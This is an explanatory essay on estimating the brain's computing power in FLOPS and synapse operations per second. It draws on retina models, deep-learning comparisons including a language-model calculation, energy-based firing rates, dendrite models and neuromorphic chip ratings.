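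Moravec's argument seems stronger. By the counts in the table, an average neuron in the retina has about 10 synapses and an average neuron in the brain has 1,000 or more. If computing happens largely at synapses, it would be odd to assume that both neurons do the same amount. Scaling by volume gives the brain's neuron 100 times as many instructions per second as the retina's, which is at least in the right direction. But energy use counts against scaling by volume. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses only about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, and multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by 4,000 gives a total of 4 × 10¹² instructions per second.

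Every multiplier also assumes that a unit of retina does about as much computing as a unit of brain. The retina has fewer connections per cell than the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), and signals run mostly in one direction through it. It also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to pass through. These differences don't clearly mean that the rest of the brain needs more computation per gram. Moravec thought the rest of the brain might need less, because the retina probably evolved unusually dense circuitry given how much vision matters to survival. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it isn't particularly simple compared with other neural circuits.

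Learning is a more serious problem, because the retina probably changes with experience much less than the rest of the brain does. An estimate scaled up from the retina may therefore leave out most of the computation that learning requires. In artificial networks, the most common training method roughly doubles the operations needed for each step, and several neuroscientists told Carlsmith that they favoured a similar allowance for the brain. If they are right, learning affects the estimate far less than the choice of multiplier does. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and some of the experts he spoke to were open to much higher figures.

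### Programs that predict the retina's spikes

Moravec's program covers only part of what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points, and adapts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) describes roughly 20 types of ganglion cell, which extract different features of the image in parallel.

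Researchers can cover the retina's remaining functions without listing them by training a neural network to predict its spikes. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. These networks predicted ganglion cells' responses nearly as accurately as the cells' own variability allows, and much more accurately than simpler models did.

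Such networks need far more arithmetic than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith calculated how much two of them require. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, is a three-layer convolutional network trained on salamander ganglion cells. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS to predict a single cell, but almost all of that is for early layers that many cells can share. If one network served 2,500 cells, it would need 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS, or about 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10¹³ FLOPS, 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

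This result depends heavily on how many cells share a network. Experiments typically record only 5 to 15 cells at once, and using a separate network for every ten cells would raise the estimate for the retina 200-fold, to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Carlsmith says he doesn't have a clear grip on how to choose the number of cells per network.

The other network, by Batty and colleagues, predicts the responses of ganglion cells in primates, which are a better guide to humans. It is a recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back in at each step. A step covers 0.83 milliseconds and takes about 10⁵ floating-point operations, so the network needs about 10⁸ FLOPS. Carlsmith assumes that each cell needs its own network, and gets 10¹⁴ FLOPS for the retina. He then scales both models up by the same kinds of ratio as before, and gets between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOPS for the brain.

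Carlsmith treats these totals as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOPS, the top of the range he gets from counting synapses and neurons. The networks were early attempts at prediction, and they are large partly because their designers had no need to keep them small. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out should multiply the computation required by 10,000 or 100,000.

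He also compares the salamander network with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that names the main object in a picture. EfficientNet-B2 can process ten colour pictures per second with about 10¹⁰ FLOPS, half what the salamander network uses, though its input has 60 times as many numbers. Some units in the early layers of such classifiers detect edges, so EfficientNet-B2 probably does some of the retina's work as well as things the retina can't do. If so, much of the salamander network's arithmetic may go towards reproducing exact spike patterns that the rest of the brain doesn't need.

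The networks also leave things out, so their figures could be too low. Their inputs are black-and-white patches of at most 50 by 50 points, they don't adapt to changes in light, and their designers tested them on a narrow range of images. Human data are still scarce. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025), for example, relies on recordings from tiger salamanders. Better data would narrow the estimates, but most of the gap between 10⁹ and 10¹³ probably comes from the difference between detecting edges and motion, the task Moravec chose, and predicting the activity of particular cells, the task Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose.

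### Comparisons with deep-learning systems

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the method to tasks that people care about for their own sake, such as recognising speech. For each task, he compared the fraction of a 10¹⁵ FLOPS machine that a trained AI system would use while working at human speed with the fraction of the brain that does the equivalent work.

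One example was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from Baidu whose results were comparable to a person's. It runs on about 10⁹ FLOPS, a millionth of the capacity of Drexler's machine. Drexler guessed that the equivalent work takes up about a thousandth of a human brain. On those figures, one brain corresponds to 10¹² FLOPS, and the machine has the capacity of 1,000 brains. From all his comparisons, he concluded that the machine probably had at least ten times the brain's capacity, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOPS or less.

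Engineers can count Deep Speech 2's operations, but the claim that recognising speech takes a thousandth of the brain is a judgement. If it takes a ten-thousandth, the brain corresponds to 10¹³ FLOPS instead of 10¹². Drexler acknowledged that these fractions were uncertain and ambiguous but thought it possible to put bounds on them. His conclusion depends on several rough guesses being wrong in different directions, but they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

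The evidence that Carlsmith collected on vision suggests that the fractions may not be well defined. In mice, the animal's movements predict activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, and the same neurons represent both the movements and what the mouse sees. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in that area in monkeys. The image could account for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. A forecaster who assigns the whole area to recognising objects would be counting neurons that also have other functions, and would underestimate the computing power needed to match the brain.

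The machine's side of the comparison is also difficult, because a network that matches people on one test may not match them on the task itself. Barbu and colleagues found that the performance of image classifiers dropped by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove helpful regularities such as familiar backgrounds and viewpoints. Later systems recovered much of the loss. People also use their eyes to judge distances and work out where to step, so even a perfect classifier would do only a small part of what human vision does.

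### A language model at speaking speed

Language models allow a comparison with a much broader human ability. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the parameters it uses for each token are connection weights, and each weight takes two operations, as in the Rubin example, so producing a token takes about two operations per parameter used.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a convenient 2026 example because its parameter count is public. It has about a trillion parameters, but it divides much of its work among 128 specialised subnetworks and uses only four of them, plus a shared one, at each step. Gerke, in *Large 4*, puts the active parameters at 49 billion, while news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports a figure of 52 billion from the documentation released with the finished weights. The difference doesn't matter here. Suppose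 that a person speaks 150 words per minute and that a token is three-quarters of a word, which makes 3.3 tokens per second:

49 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 operations = 9.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token

9.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token × 3.3 tokens per second ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPS

This leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to the text before it, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Rounding up to 10¹² FLOPS leaves some room for that and for faster speech.

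With the right software and enough memory, about 10¹² FLOPS is enough to produce fluent text on a huge range of subjects as fast as a person can speak. That is a thousandth of the 10¹⁵ FLOPS that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for everything the brain does.

Getting from there to a figure for the whole brain is much harder, because the calculation also needs Drexler's other fraction, the share of the brain that the task uses. If holding a conversation uses a tenth of the brain, the method gives 10¹³ FLOPS, and if it uses a thousandth, 10¹⁵. Neuroscientists have not agreed on this share. A conversation draws on memory, reasoning and knowledge of the listener as well as grammar, so a tenth seems easier to defend than a thousandth, but that is a guess about where in the brain thinking happens.

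It is also unclear whether the model and the speaker are doing the same task. According to Mistral, the model handles more than 160 languages, which no person does, but a person learns during a conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. The calculation also leaves out the computation used in training. Some models write out their working at length before they answer, and a model that wrote 30 tokens of working for every token the listener heard would need about 10¹³ FLOPS to keep up. Mistral Large 4 isn't the most capable model available. Gerke notes that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic outperform it in programming, but those companies don't publish the parameter counts that the calculation needs.

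The calculation also understates the hardware needed. At its 16-bit peak, a single Rubin processor could deliver about 12,000 times the calculated 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, but news.at reports that all the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight graphics processors. The machine has to keep all trillion parameters in memory because any of them might be needed for the next token, and at 16 bits each they fill two terabytes. For one conversation at speaking speed, the hardware requirement therefore depends much more on memory capacity than on arithmetic speed.

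## Counting synapse operations in the brain

Counting events in the brain directly avoids having to guess what share of the brain a task uses. Most estimators count synapse operations, where one operation is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The unit includes the spike's immediate effect on the receiving neuron. It excludes lasting changes, such as a synapse growing stronger, and anything the neuron does with its inputs after they arrive.

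The formula for a whole brain has two inputs:

synapse operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

Merkle used round figures for both:

10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the same formula with lower inputs. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and it treats each synapse operation as one traversed edge, hence TEPS.) Its low and high estimates are:

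1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ synapse operations per second

3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ synapse operations per second

Merkle's figure is between 16 and 560 times as high. His synapse count accounts for a factor of 3 to 6, and his firing rate for a factor of 5 to 100.

The formula is an approximation because it uses averages. An exact count would multiply each neuron's firing rate by the number of synapses on its own axon and add up the results. Using averages gives the same answer only if busy neurons have about as many synapses as quiet ones. Suppose one neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once every ten seconds, and another has 100 synapses and fires ten times per second. Each produces 1,000 synapse operations per second, so the true total is 2,000. The formula multiplies 10,100 synapses by an average rate of 5.05 and gives about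 51,000. AI Impacts assumes the brain has no such imbalance but hasn't checked.

### How anatomists count synapses

Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across and begin to decay soon after death. *Imaging Synaptic Density* calls electron microscopy the gold standard for counting them, because no other technique shows a synapse directly. Microscopists image a sample one thin layer at a time, stack the images into a three-dimensional block, mark every synapse and divide the count by the volume. To avoid bias from synapses at the edges, they draw a frame inside the block and exclude any synapse that is incomplete or touches certain faces of the frame.

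*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a recent study of the human entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, identified 12,974 synapses in 63 blocks and kept 8,605 after discarding those at the edges. The counts for three sets of blocks work out at 0.46 to 0.52 synapses per cubic micrometre. Another study, *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, found 0.33 to 0.47 in people whose brain tissue contained small deposits called corpora amylacea.

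The 63 sampled blocks together make up only about 1/35,000 of a cubic millimetre. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* estimates that searching for synapses manually takes about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would take 100 million hours.

Scaling up from samples like these still gives a reasonable total. The human cortex weighs about 475 grams, so its volume is about 475 cubic centimetres. At 0.33 to 0.52 synapses per cubic micrometre, it would contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is probably somewhat high, because the entorhinal samples left out the space occupied by cell bodies and blood vessels.

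AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from an older count of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. That count comes from multiplying 20 billion neurons by an average of 7,000 synapses each. AI Impacts found no convincing figures for synapse density in the rest of the brain, so it extrapolated from the neocortex, which makes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. If synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, the whole brain has 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if in proportion to energy use, 2.3 times as many. This gives a range of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

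A common mistake is to multiply 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 100 billion neurons, which gives 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is wrong because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each. Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, with Merkle's count at the top.

### How energy limits the firing rate

Recordings tend to overstate the average firing rate because they miss neurons that hardly fire during the experiment. According to AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, about 90% of neurons may be silent in this sense. Recordings from visual areas averaged 3 to 4 spikes per second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Dividing these rates by ten to allow for the silent neurons gives roughly 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second.

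Energy use provides a separate check. During a spike, sodium ions flow into the cell, and pumps then push them out. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, and one ATP molecule removes three sodium ions. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated that at least 2.88 × 10⁸ sodium ions must enter a rodent neuron to produce a spike. They multiplied this by four because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, which partly cancels the sodium's effect. Pumping out the resulting 11.5 × 10⁸ ions takes 3.84 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP.

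Peter Lennie adapted their analysis to the larger neurons of the human cortex in 2003. AI Impacts sets out his calculation:

1. Brain scans of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, powers the ion pumps, since a drug that blocks them cuts energy use by about 50%.
3. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
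4. A spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 60 seconds ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹) ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

This result is sensitive to small errors because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If resting cells used 10% less energy than Lennie thought, a third more would be left for spikes. But even if the cortex used all its energy for spikes, its neurons could average only about 1.4 per second at Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike. Carlsmith reports that Lennie got 0.94 spikes per second when he chose inputs that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. Merkle's rate of 10 looks far too high by these estimates.

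Later work has lowered the estimate of the energy a spike uses. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports measurements in which the sodium entering during a spike was 25% above the theoretical minimum, whereas Attwell and Laughlin had assumed 300% above it. With the new figure, their calculation gives 2.88 × 10⁸ × 1.25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP, under a third of their original estimate. This matches the revised rodent figure of 1.19 × 10⁸ in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*.

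If Lennie's whole energy use per spike fell by the same proportion, his estimate of 0.16 would rise to about 0.5. The correction is probably smaller, because synapses turned out to use more energy than the early budgets allowed. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that Attwell, Laughlin and Lennie underestimated how often synapses release transmitter. In the original rodent budget, summarised in *Synapses*, spikes used 47% of the energy and the currents they cause in receiving neurons used 34%. The revised shares are about 20% and 50%.

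The new measurements therefore don't change AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying this by his synapse counts gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

### The published estimates

Carlsmith's literature review collects estimates by Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. The table gives the inputs to each estimate, their product, and the published per-second figure.

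| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Synapse operations per second | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ synapse operations |
| Mead 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ "complex operations" |
| Freitas 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ bits, or about 10¹² FLOPS |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ "ops" |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
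| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ calculations |
| Sarpeshkar 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ FLOPS |

Mead's figure appears to contain a mistake, since his inputs multiply to 10¹⁷. In his 2005 version, Kurzweil derives his rate of 200 per second from a neuron's "reset time" of five milliseconds. That rate is close to the fastest a neuron can fire, so his figure describes the brain's capacity rather than its actual use.

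Most of the spread comes from the two inputs, synapse count and firing rate, as Carlsmith observed of the simpler estimates. Bostrom's synapse count is 50 times Freitas's and his firing rate is ten times as high, so his product is 500 times as large. Tegmark and Merkle used the same number of synapses, and their results differ tenfold only because their firing rates do. The lowest and highest products in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of 100 if Carlsmith's ranges are used for both inputs.

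Some of the remaining spread comes from how the estimates convert synapse operations into computer operations. Freitas counted each synapse operation as one bit and 64 of them as one floating-point operation, because large supercomputers worked with 64-bit words. Bostrom assumed that each signal carried five bits and counted each bit as an operation. Tegmark counted a synapse operation as one floating-point operation, Sarpeshkar as 50, and Kurzweil, in 2005, as 1,000 calculations. Kurzweil's value is 64,000 times Freitas's, a difference that is easy to miss when results are given only in "operations", "calculations" or "FLOPS".

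### What one synapse operation is worth

Carlsmith's low estimate is one floating-point operation per synapse operation. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program simulating a synapse doesn't need to multiply. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synapse's strength to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. An artificial neural network uses two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, but its inputs resemble firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If conveying a rate took ten spikes, two operations would do the work of all ten, which is 0.2 operations per spike.

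Counting a spike as a single addition treats its effect as immediate and complete. In a synapse, the transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, which close over the following milliseconds. The membrane's conductance, the ease with which ions cross it, therefore rises and then falls. As a result, two spikes that arrive close together can push a neuron past its threshold when the same two spikes further apart would not. Sarpeshkar treats this rise and fall as central to what a synapse does. He allows 40 floating-point operations for it, plus at least one for applying the synapse's strength and at least ten for learning.

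Experts whom Carlsmith consulted were less convinced that the details matter. Marblestone told him that a model without the time course gives the wrong output, because incoming spikes have to add up properly. But both he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought it likely that a model could summarise the changing conductance fairly cheaply or leave it out. Carlsmith sets his high estimate at 100 operations, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure for conductance with room for things he may have missed. His range for synaptic transmission is therefore:

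10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second × 1 to 100 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS

Counting synapse operations by spikes assumes that the computer does no work for a synapse between spikes. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically each millisecond, for a total of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only one in 1,000 to 10,000 of those updates coincides with a spike. A simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) avoided this waste by updating neurons at regular time steps but processing synapses only when spikes arrived.

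### What the count leaves out

Many spikes that reach a synapse release no transmitter and have no immediate effect. The probability of release varies from less than 0.1 at some synapses to more than 0.9 at others. If it averaged 0.2, only a fifth of synapse operations would change the receiving neuron's voltage. The fraction may be higher in human cortex, because *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes synapses there with large release zones, consistent with high reliability. A computer can imitate random failures with little computation by drawing a random number for each spike. Carlsmith suspects that the brain tolerates unreliable synapses largely because reliable ones take more resources. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed neuron models, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

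Lower precision reduces the hardware a computer needs but not the number of operations. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 levels, while other work suggests that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Nvidia's Rubin GPU does 8-bit arithmetic up to 530 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic.

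The importance of exact spike timing is harder to settle. If only firing rates matter, a computer can handle many spikes as one number and needs less than one operation per synapse operation. If exact timing matters, the computer may need very short time steps. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that some simulated networks need steps of around a thousandth of a millisecond, so anything computed at every step would take 1,000 times as many operations as with one-millisecond steps. Some brain circuits do rely on precise timing, such as those barn owls use to work out the direction of a sound.

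The whole brain seems unlikely to depend on such precise spike timing. Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, and within half a second the network's firing pattern had completely reorganised. Noise in real neurons shifts spikes all the time, yet the brain keeps working. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

A larger omission is the process that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes. There are thousands of times as many synapses as neurons, but a simulation may have to check each neuron 1,000 times per second, while each synapse receives a spike about once per second or less, so the two ratios roughly cancel. Simulating this process in 10¹¹ neurons takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPS with Izhikevich's simplified model and about 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, however few spikes arrive. The total falls if the computer doesn't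 have to do the work at every step. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 operations, the number needed to simulate one millisecond of Hodgkin–Huxley, only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, this reduces 10¹⁷ FLOPS to about 10¹⁴.

Learning could add few or many operations, depending on how synapses change. In the classic type of learning rule, called Hebbian, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps three to five floating-point operations. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed a more elaborate synapse with several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimates very loosely that it requires 2 to 30 times as many operations as a synapse with a single strength.

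Some physical changes involved in learning are far too rare to matter to the total. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Learning and everything else besides ordinary signalling use less than half of the cortex's energy, according to Lennie's figures. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total.

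Carlsmith estimates that learning takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations per synapse operation, which is within the range he had already set for transmission. This estimate assumes that learning happens when spikes arrive. If every synapse instead needed even one operation per millisecond to track its recent history, learning alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also adjust individual ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses. Neuroscientists know too little about learning to rule this out, though Carlsmith doesn't think ignorance is itself a reason to favour the higher figures.

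### Computation in dendrites

The simplest neuron models add up all the inputs at a single point. In real neurons, inputs arrive at different places on branching dendrites and can interact before they reach the cell body. Dendrites can also generate spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendrites in living rats and found 5 to 10 times as many spikes there as in cell bodies. Because spikes use energy, these dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

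Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of the tree limits how much computation dendrites can add. Many models of dendrites add up the inputs on each branch and apply a nonlinear function to the sum, for example one that stays near zero until the sum passes a threshold. A tree cannot have more such branch points than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one floating-point operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function:

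- With no dendrites, the neuron takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations per time step.
- With ten branches of 100 inputs each, it takes 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120.

The branches add only 11%. Even a separate nonlinear function for every input would raise the cost only about 11-fold.

But this limit assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step, and it is much weaker if the computer works only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one addition to process. If the neuron also has 100 branches, and the computer evaluates all of them every millisecond at ten operations each, the total is about 1,000 operations per millisecond instead of one. In a brain of 10¹¹ such neurons, this raises the requirement from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

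Most models of dendrites use fewer branches than that. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) predicted the output of a detailed neuron model using a two-layer network, with one layer for the branches and one for the cell body. This network explained 94% of the variation in the output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Dendrites therefore made a difference, but a small number of extra operations captured most of their effect.

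### How large a network it takes to imitate a neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) found much greater complexity in another detailed neuron model. They simulated a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, from the fifth of the cortex's six layers. They fed it random spikes at 1,278 synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes at each millisecond. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, did not fit well. But a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and predicted spikes accurately to the millisecond.

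Carlsmith, working from their 2020 preprint, calculated the arithmetic this takes. Each layer looks at a window of 35 time steps:

First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-and-add steps

If we round up to 10 million steps per simulated millisecond and count each step as two floating-point operations, simulating one cell takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS. A brain of 10¹¹ such cells would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS. At one spike per second per synapse, each synapse operation would equal about 16 million floating-point operations, far more than the 100 that Carlsmith allows for transmission.

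Most of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond to the local voltage as well as to the transmitter and have long-lasting effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

The large network is evidence that dendrites do something complicated, but its size doesn't measure how much computation the neuron performs. Beniaguev and colleagues described it as an upper bound, because a smaller network that nobody has found yet might do as well. They also required the network to reproduce voltages and spike times very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not need that precision. But the simulated cell is a simplification, and a real neuron might be harder to imitate.

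A more basic objection, which applies equally to the retina networks that predict exact spikes, is that a system can be hard to predict without doing much useful work. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but which nobody can use to run a supercomputer's programs. To get around this objection, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test in which a single living neuron is trained to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

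Simulating a neuron in detail might take far more operations than doing the same useful work directly. One neuron in the locust helps the insect jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body computes a logarithm, a sum and a product. A detailed simulation of that behaviour would take a huge number of operations, but a program that only had to trigger the jump at the right time could do the same mathematics in a few.

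## Counting synapse operations in machines

Engineers who built computers for neural networks in the late 1980s faced Merkle's problem with machines rather than brains. Running a network consisted almost entirely of multiplying signals by connection weights and adding the products. Buyers could tell little from MIPS or FLOPS ratings about how fast a machine could do this, so engineers began to count the connections it could process per second.

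### Connections per second

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a five-month review of neural networks that began in October 1987. The final report, *Neural Network Study* (1989), rates a machine by how many connections it can store and how many it can process per second. Processing a connection takes one multiplication and one addition, together called a multiply-accumulate.

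The table shows five of the 14 machines in the study. Its last column is storage divided by speed, which gives the time a machine needs to go once through all the connections it can store.

| Machine | Connections stored | Connections per second | Time to use each one once |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 seconds |
| VAX | 32 million | 100,000 | 320 seconds |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million | 5 seconds |
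| MX-1/16 (projected) | 50 million | 120 million | 0.4 seconds |
| Cray X-MP | 2 million | 50 million | 0.04 seconds |

Machines can rank differently on the two numbers. A VAX could store 16 times as many connections as the Cray but took over five minutes to go through them.

The study also plots animals on these two axes. A fly processes 10⁹ connections per second, about 100 times the study's rough figure for the simulators of the day. A human, with 10¹⁴ connections and 10¹⁶ connections per second, falls outside the chart's range.

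Merkle published the same total of 10¹⁶ in the same year, but the agreement is a coincidence. DARPA's figures imply 10¹⁴ synapses that each operate 100 times per second, whereas Merkle assumed 10¹⁵ synapses that each operate 10 times per second. According to the energy estimates, both rates are far too high.

Putting animals and machines on one axis also hides a difference in how they work. A conventional program processes every connection on each pass, whether or not a signal has arrived. If 99 of every 100 signals in a network are zero, the program's rate in connections per second is 100 times the rate at which signals have an effect.

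Training a network requires changing its weights as well as using them, so engineers measured training speed separately, in connection updates per second. An update meant calculating a new weight and storing it, but some builders also used the word whenever a program processed a connection.

### What a chip does in one synapse operation

A neuromorphic chip imitates spiking neurons and synapses in its circuits. A connection on such a chip has work to do only when a spike arrives, so makers rate the chips in synapse operations per second, abbreviated SOPS. For a given network running on a chip:

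SOPS = number of neurons × average firing rate × average number of active synapses per neuron

Synapse operations in hardware can be counted with the same formula as in the brain, by multiplying the number of neurons by their firing rate and by the number of synapses each neuron reaches. A network of a million neurons that each fire 20 times per second and reach 128 synapses carries out 2.56 × 10⁹ synapse operations per second.

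IBM's TrueNorth chip is a simple example of what happens in one operation. According to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014), it has 4,096 cores, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses between them. Each core is a grid in which 256 input lines cross 256 neurons, and a stored bit at each crossing records whether there is a synapse. The core works as follows:

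1. A spike arrives on one of the input lines.
2. The core reads the 256 bits along that line to find which neurons it connects to.
3. Each connected neuron adds a weight, chosen from four stored values, to the number that represents its voltage.
4. Once per millisecond, each neuron applies a leak to its voltage and compares the result with its threshold. If the voltage has reached the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets.

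Each addition in step 3 is one synapse operation. The work in step 4 doesn't count towards SOPS, although the chip must do it for all one million neurons a thousand times per second.

*One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, by IBM's project leader (Modha, 2014), gives TrueNorth's power consumption as 70 milliwatts and its efficiency as 46 billion SOPS per watt, which together imply about 3.2 × 10⁹ SOPS. That efficiency is for a typical network. On networks with high spike rates and many active synapses, the chip reaches 400 billion SOPS per watt, according to the research team (reported in EDACafe, 2019). This is probably because the chip uses some power whether or not spikes arrive, and a busy network spreads this power over more operations.

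A maker can therefore raise a chip's SOPS per watt almost ninefold just by testing it on a busier network. The brain's figure gets no such boost, because its neurons rarely fire. At Sarpeshkar's 12 watts, the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second still come to 8 × 10¹¹ to 8 × 10¹³ per watt, at least twice TrueNorth's better figure.

### Dividing a machine's rating by the brain's count

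Larger machines have ratings that look comparable to a brain's. Intel says its Hala Point system can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* also describes DeepSouth, a machine that researchers at Western Sydney University announced in December 2023. They rated it at 228 trillion synapse operations per second and said this equalled the human brain's rate.

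The table divides each figure by the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

| Machine | SOPS | Basis of the figure | Multiple of 10¹³ | Multiple of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 3.2 × 10⁹ | Typical network, from power and efficiency | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| DeepSouth | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | Makers' announcement | 23 | 0.23 |
| Hala Point | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | Maker's maximum, with 8-bit weights | 38 | 0.38 |

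The claim that DeepSouth equals the brain depends on choosing one estimate of the brain's rate from a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ SOPS. Researchers could announce any machine rated within that range as the first to match a brain, including one 20 times slower than DeepSouth.

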